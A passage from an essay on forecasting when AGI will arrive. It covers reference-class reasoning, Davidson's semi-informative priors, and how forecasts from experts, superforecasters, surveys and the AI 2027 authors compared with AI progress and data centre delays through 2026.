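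Two reviewers on LessWrong defended the phrase "outside view". One had found that remembering to take the outside view often improved their predictions, and pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody has given up those words. The other found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, without assuming that either was better. A commenter elsewhere suggested saying "an outside view", since there is usually more than one. Kokotajlo found a milder version of his advice sensible but stood by the original. Even if the reviewers are right about the general distinction, a claim that AI will probably be late is much easier to assess when the speaker names the cases it is based on.

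Yudkowsky doubted that new words would help. He predicted that people would pick whichever class gave the answer they wanted and call the result reference-class forecasting. Under his test, a forecaster is using an analogy if the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. He noted that in the successful experiments, each new case came from the same source as the old ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. He wanted large classes of closely matching cases rather than five historical events that happened to end the same way.

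Another commenter replied that this is a matter of degree, because even treating next year's shopping like last year's takes some judgement. The test is also easier to pass when the class is very mixed. AGI might belong to the class of "all ambitious human undertakings", but their completion times vary so much that membership would be of very little help in predicting a date.

### Davidson's estimate

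In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson made one of the few detailed attempts to forecast AGI from reference classes. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method. Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which can estimate the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt, there had been 65 failures by 2021, and the chance of success in the next year was 1 in 67, or about 1.5%. But the rule also implies a 50% chance in the field's first year and a 91% chance within ten years, both far too high.

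Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, based on how often people had succeeded at comparable things. These included about ten ambitious technologies that serious fields were trying to develop, past inventions that transformed society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. In his preferred version, a starting chance of 1 in N becomes 1 in (N + n) after n failures. Epoch AI gives his starting chance as 4%, but this seems to be a slip. If each calendar year counts as one attempt, a 4% starting chance would produce a 14% chance of AGI by 2036, whereas Davidson's figure was 4%, which implies a starting chance of about 1 in 300. Sixty-five years of failure then lower the yearly chance only to about 1 in 365, so the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence that it is distant.

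The results depend heavily on what counts as an attempt:

| One attempt | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% rise in total years of research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% rise in the compute of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson gave the three definitions of an attempt equal weight and settled on 8% overall. Even after careful work on the reference classes, the estimate still depends on judgement, because the central figure varies almost fourfold with the definition used. By Yudkowsky's test, the comparison with mathematical conjectures is probably an analogy.

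Davidson acknowledged that the method ignores how close AI already is to AGI, and thought this made its near-term figures too high because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Kokotajlo cited Davidson's classes in 2021 as an example of people actually using the method, but by 2023 he gave the approach little weight. In the calendar-year version, five more years without AGI lower the chance for 2036 from 4% to under 3%, even though AI systems became far more capable in those years. The estimate is a poor guide to the next ten years, but it is still a reasonable answer to someone who thinks AGI this century is absurd, because it reaches about 20% by 2100 with almost no information about AI.

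### Projects and levels of ability

Some AI milestones are projects, such as building a data centre or releasing a product. These have a plan and a date, and other companies have finished similar work, so reference-class forecasting should suit them about as well as it suits a tram line. Even AI research can be planned as a project. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field, proposed that ten people work for two months and expected a significant advance on at least one major problem. One LessWrong commenter compared that plan with other ambitious scientific and industrial projects, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme.

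Several labs are working towards AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, and the date depends on whichever gets there first. Suppose that three labs plan to take equally long and that each one's overrun is drawn independently from the invented researcher's ten ratios, which had a median of 1.6. The median ratio for the first lab to finish is only 1.2. One lab giving up also matters less when others are still working. Real labs buy from the same chip suppliers and get stuck on the same technical problems, so having several of them reduces the delay by less than this, but a typical project's overrun is still likely to overstate it.

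AI capabilities depend on projects, since a late data centre delays the training runs planned for it. But past growth in compute already reflects data centres that opened late, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then adds a correction for delays would count them twice. A correction makes more sense when the next stage of growth needs a different kind of project, such as the chip factories that Cotra expected to slow growth.

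People also confuse an ability with its widespread use. Kokotajlo thought AI labs would use automated engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy. Erdil expected even perfect digital copies of productive workers to take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately. The time earlier technologies took to spread would be a sensible reference class for that delay.

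## How AI forecasts have compared with events

### The first forecasts

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took 39 years, an overrun ratio of about 4. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. The ratio is about the same if the Robbins conjecture counts, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program proved in 1996.

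Moravec's forecast for 2010 was wrong for a different reason. Supercomputers reached the speed he thought was needed to match a human brain well before then, but nobody had software that could use that speed to perform as well as a person.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed the early record in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He found that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate how optimistic the field was. After about 1973 few experts expected human-level AI soon, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The famous failed forecasts therefore come mainly from one period and a few people. Because they are famous partly for having failed, they can't be used to estimate how often AI forecasts fail.

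### Forecasts about mathematics

More recently, AI advances have often come sooner than forecasters predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions made in 2022 by 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters", who have a proven record of predicting world events. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

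The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts gave a 21.4% chance to the score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems, 25% to the result on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 43.5% to the result on QuALITY, a reading test. None of these is a large miss, since things with a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. Better language models raised all three scores, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three independent ones, which would have had a combined chance of about 2%.

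Forecasters can learn from such a surprise. Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores in 2021, and he writes in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the first year's scores were far above what most forecasters thought likely. He then made his own forecasts for mid-2023. His MATH forecast was slightly too high, with the result at the 41st percentile of his range, and his MMLU forecast was slightly too low, with the result at the 66th.

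The largest forecasting error was about unsolved problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, whereas the median estimate implied a wait of about 29 years. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

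Forecasts made closer to the event were not much better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Panel members with higher estimates often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps in "a year or year and a half". Those with lower estimates mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, solved that problem, Navier–Stokes, about 20 months after the statement. This shows how a delay in one laboratory's project can be a poor guide to when an ability arrives.

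A question's wording can also push forecasts later. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, which includes the time for peer review and publication.

### Outsiders and company leaders

Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite possible. He later scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd counts his own forecasts among the misses.

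In August 2025 he joined the expert panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected that AI would take until the end of 2026 to reach an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that rate in April.

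Todd attributes part of his error to not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. That was a sensible response to uncertainty, but the faster rate continued and those forecasts were too low. One 18-month period is too little evidence to tell whether the same caution would usually be a mistake. His median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he was right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

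Company leaders were the main group to expect progress sooner than it came. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18, an overrun ratio of between 1 and 3. That is about what one might expect from people describing their own projects. Outsiders overestimated how long progress would take, as the observers of the computer tutorial did. Leaders also have other reasons to be optimistic, such as raising money.

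### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Another group of outsiders made much better forecasts for FrontierMath. The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly its newsletter readers and followers on X, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

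| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; skilled human = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
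| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The errors go both ways, so the survey doesn't support a general rule that AI forecasts underestimate the pace of progress. Some forecasters guessed too low on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The revenue error is harder to excuse, because the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of it. Even the bolder forecasters, who tripled the starting figure, would have reached only $19.2 billion from the correct $6.4 billion, while actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

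People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected them sooner. Forecasters like benchmarks because they can check the results, but Epoch AI notes that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real research. Someone can therefore predict every score correctly and still think that high scores are weak evidence of when AI will replace researchers.

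### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over all the programming at a leading AI company early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. When it was published, 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, though his median had moved to 2028 during the writing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, another co-author suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If so, there was about a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly, and a modest delay doesn't show that the authors fell for the planning fallacy.

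In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gave a pace multiplier of about 0.65, meaning that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up AI research much less than the scenario implied, mainly because AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

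The multiplier depends on how one averages these results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, so the authors averaged by category to stop compute from dominating. A simple average would have been 0.75, and the median 0.84. The score for a single measure can also depend on the baseline. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was growing at 0.66 times the pace on a graph the authors had published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central run of their actual model, growth was 1.04 times the predicted pace.

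To turn a multiplier into a date, divide the predicted wait by it:

24 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 37 months.

At 0.65 of the predicted pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would arrive around May 2028. At 0.75, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace. By February 2026, about ten months after publication, AI progress at the 0.65 rate had covered 6.5 months of the scenario. If progress had matched the predicted pace from then on, the remaining 17.5 months would have ended in July 2027. The scenario's forecasters expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which would add further delay.

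In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and used 0.75 to calculate dates. The estimate may have risen partly because they had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute. Some events in the scenario had also not happened. In the scenario, China is merging its AI companies' efforts into a national project by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

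### How the authors' dates moved

The next table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

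| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

During the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo's expected wait grew from a little over three years to nearly five, a pattern that resembles Hofstadter's law. By April, he had moved the date earlier because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. He cut his estimate of the time it takes for the length of task AI can handle to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that AI could replace a company's programmers once it could reliably do tasks that take a person one year, instead of three. If the doubling time stays at four months, the lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings and brings the date forward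 by about six months.

Forecasters can overcorrect for optimism, as Lifland's earlier forecasts may show. In 2021 his median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards early dates. By April 2025 he had moved it to 2031. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can say how wrong 2060 was, but he now thinks he corrected far too much.

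The latest change in these forecasts is the largest. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, and that it had reached this level five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. All of them now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

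Much of this change depends on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The authors also wrote the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Still, a pace multiplier can evidently go out of date within a year. In February they judged AI's contribution to research to be well behind the scenario, and nine months later it appeared to be ahead.

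### Cotra and Erdil since 2023

Cotra and Erdil have both shortened their timelines since the 2023 debate, but their newer forecasts aren't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's. The debate was about remote jobs, whereas the AI Futures Project now predicts several other milestones. Since August, the project has also assumed in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a late arrival wouldn't count against them if governments did.

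Cotra's short-term forecasts placed third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, but her older compute-based model had one badly wrong input. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that she came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. A thousandfold improvement takes 26 years at 30% a year and a little over six at 200%. She had extended a real trend, but the wrong one, because her figure came mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task.

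Erdil's forecasts are harder to score. Epoch AI says that he has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, and that he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks show about progress towards human-level AI. Rapid benchmark gains are therefore weaker evidence against his view than they might seem. AI that speeds up research by 1.7 times would be stronger evidence, because he expected automating research to be the hardest stage.

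### Late data centres and early abilities

Many AI data centres were running late, even though AI abilities were arriving early. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported that developers planned to finish 140 data centres with a capacity of 16 gigawatts in 2026, but that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed. Axios reported in *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

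Some projects had already been delayed. The developer QTS had announced nearly five gigawatts of projects since January 2024. It had committed to finishing about a quarter of that capacity by the end of 2025, but that quarter was still under construction, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed*. Oracle moved several data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. By October, at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused during 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*.

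Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reported that satellite images suggested about 40% of US data centers due in 2026 were at risk of delay, with major projects more than three months late, although the companies denied this. A three-month delay on a build of 12 to 18 months is an overrun ratio of about 1.2, similar to that of a typical large software project. SynMax, which analysed the images, also found in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that construction had become five months faster, but the finding excludes projects that never broke ground.

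In February, the AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with *AI 2027*, except possibly for the largest training run. This fits Kokotajlo's distinction between steps and trends, since a company can finish one data centre late while the industry's total compute keeps growing as expected.

Promises about AI products and their use by a given date have been less accurate than forecasts of AI's abilities. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included AI writing 90% of code and AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and a pass-or-fail grade treats a few months' delay like a complete failure.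 But use of AI at work grew faster than most of Todd's fellow panel members expected. They had predicted that AI would assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted 5.7%.
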